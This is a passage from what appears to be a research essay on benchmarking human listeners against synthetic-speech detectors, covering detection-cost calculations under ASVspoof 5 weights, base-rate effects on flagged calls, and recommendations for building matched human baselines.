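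Other parts of the design would work well elsewhere. Tang and Groh report separate reliability figures for each kind of recording and estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much listeners disagree. They advise researchers to report results for real and synthetic recordings separately. They also note that the ten most active listeners gave 30% of all judgments and show that excluding them doesn't change the ranking of models, a check that many listening studies could run.

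*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a useful reporting standard, although it covers tests of AI systems' chemical and biological knowledge. It asks developers to report the number of people in the human baseline, their results, and any important difference between their test and the AI's. Developers have to justify summarising the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the AI. If there is no human baseline, they have to explain why and defend the reference point they used instead.

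In voice studies, the differences between the human and detector tests are often the most informative part. Barrington's listeners heard two labelled examples of the clones they were about to judge, and Ivory's heard four, whereas a detector tested on an unseen generator has had no examples from it.

### What listeners cost under the ASVspoof 5 weights

The ASVspoof 5 cost function, under which accepting every clip costs 1, puts people and detectors on one scale. Müller and Choong's players rejected 35.9% of the real clips, an error that counts 1.90 times, and accepted 28.8% of the fakes:

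1.90 × 0.359 + 0.288 ≈ 0.97

The other rows use the same calculation. The last column estimates the listeners' detection cost if they had used the best possible criterion for these weights, assuming bell curves of equal width for real and synthetic speech.

| Listeners | Real clips rejected | Fakes accepted | Cost | Cost at the best criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | 32.2% | 27.0% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
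| Müller and Choong | 35.9% | 28.8% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 32.6% | 39.2% | 1.01 | 0.90 |
| Ivory and colleagues | 43.5% | 48.6% | 1.31 | 1.00 |

Under these weights, a bank that relied on Barrington's listeners would do slightly worse than one that believed every caller. The listeners could hear a difference, but they called clips fake far too readily for a setting where 95% of callers are genuine. They had no reason to call fewer clips fake, since half of the clips in their test were fake and nobody told them how each kind of mistake would be weighted. At the best criterion, Müller and Choong's players would reject only about 12% of real clips but accept about 59% of the fakes.

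Listeners who rarely suspect a fake do about as well. In the WhatsApp experiment with unwarned listeners, one in 31 suspected the fake. If we assume that these listeners never doubt a genuine message, their cost is also about 0.97.

Each of these costs comes from a group's average operating point, a single pair of error rates, so comparing 0.97 with a detector's minimum cost is unfair to the listeners. The last column corrects for this only by assuming the shape of the listeners' ROC curve, which researchers could draw if they had confidence ratings. In Mai and colleagues' data, yes-or-no answers alone give an area under the curve of about 70%, while the ratings gave 74% to 76%, so listeners' confidence carried some information beyond their answers.

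People's confidence may not track their accuracy with better clones. Ivory and colleagues tested how well confidence separated each person's correct answers from their mistakes, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all, and found 0.48 for voices. A separate comparison showed slightly higher confidence in correct answers (3.83 against 3.74 out of 5). The two analyses point in opposite directions, and any link is faint. In Terblanche and colleagues' test, the people who were absolutely sure that nothing had fooled them seemed to be the least accurate, though that trend was not significant. Asking people for the probability that a clip is synthetic, and paying them more for well-judged probabilities, might produce better curves than asking how sure they feel.

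Comparing detection costs across studies is still risky because the clips differ. The closest match is Müller and Choong's result for fakes from ASVspoof 5, where players caught 85.9%. Combined with their error rate on real clips, that gives a cost of 0.82, or about 0.62 at the best criterion. AASIST, the better of the two baseline detectors in the closed condition of Wang and colleagues' challenge, had a minimum cost of 0.71, while the best entries reached 0.24 without outside data and 0.08 with it. So people may have done better than the organisers' baseline and clearly worse than the best entries. However, the players' real clips came from three collections, and the game may not have used the same ASVspoof 5 recordings as the challenge.

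### When one call in 100 is fake

Nobody knows what share of calls use synthetic speech, but 5% would be very high for most phone lines. If 100 of 10,000 calls were fake, listeners like those in the 2026 game would flag about 71 of the fakes and 3,554 of the 9,900 genuine calls. Only about one in 51 of the 3,625 flagged calls would be fake.

| Who judges the 10,000 calls | Fakes flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Share of flags that are right |
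|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 listeners | 71 | 3,554 | 2% |
| The same listeners, flagging only 1% of genuine calls | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| A detector with a 5.5% error rate on both kinds | 94 or 95 | 544 or 545 | 15% |

The detector's row uses the 94.5% overall accuracy of Müller and Choong's detector and assumes the same error rate on real and fake clips. The detector does much better than the listeners, but about six in seven of its warnings would still be false. If the listeners were told to be more careful about raising warnings, they would stop bothering customers with false ones but would miss 92 of the 100 fakes.

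Accuracy alone does not show this. On these 10,000 calls, the listeners would be about 64% accurate, the detector 94.5%, and a clerk who accepted every call 99%. A benchmark should therefore report the two error rates separately, so that a bank can work out the result for its own share of fakes. It should also report the cost of accepting every call, a baseline that requires no testing of listeners or detectors.

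### Building a matched test

People and detectors should judge the same clips, and the clips should sound as they would in actual use. A bank's benchmark, for example, should pass real and fake speech through the same phone codecs. The fakes should include clips from current commercial services and codec language models, which people find hardest to detect. The benchmark should report results separately for each type of generator.

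The detector should not have trained on any of those generators. People's past exposure is harder to control, because many listeners hear commercial synthetic voices in videos every week. Lavan and colleagues suspect that such exposure could make people better at detecting synthetic speech, so researchers should at least ask listeners about it.

Researchers should set the detector's threshold before the test, using other recordings, and tell listeners what share of the clips to expect to be fake and how heavily each type of error counts. Listeners and the detector would then have to balance missed fakes against false alarms under the same conditions.

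"Humans" is too vague a description of the comparison group. Ivory's participants were under 31, fluent in English and free of hearing problems, and few of the grandparents whom scammers call fit that description. A report should give the listeners' ages and languages, whether they knew the speakers, what warning they had, how they heard the clips, and whether they learned the correct answers during the test.

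A baseline for the average warned listener doesn't have to be expensive. Paying 300 people $5 each to judge 40 clips apiece would provide 12,000 judgments for $1,500, enough for 30 on each of 400 clips.

### One baseline or several

A single simple baseline lets readers compare this year's detectors with last year's, and a small research group has the resources to measure it. It also prevents cherry-picking. With seven baselines available, a company could advertise its product's large lead over unwarned listeners, while a critic could report that the same product only ties with a calibrated crowd.

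These are good reasons to have a default, and the best candidate is the average warned listener judging one clip at a time, because this test is cheap and close to the detector's own task. But they don't justify reusing one number. Listeners' d′ has ranged from about 0.04 to 2.5 across experiments since 2015, mostly because the fakes, the real recordings and the instructions changed. A benchmark can keep the same procedure, but should repeat it with new listeners whenever it adds new generators. A developer who makes a claim about a particular use, such as protecting families from scams, should also test the people who would have to judge the audio without a detector, however much more that costs.

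Even a well-measured default human baseline can mislead if a benchmark reports only whether the detector or the listeners did better. AASIST's 43% equal error rate on recordings from the internet corresponds to a d′ of about 0.35, while Ivory's listeners scored 0.20 on polished voice clones. A detector with a d′ of 0.35 on clips like Ivory's could truthfully be advertised as better than people, though it would be only slightly better than chance.
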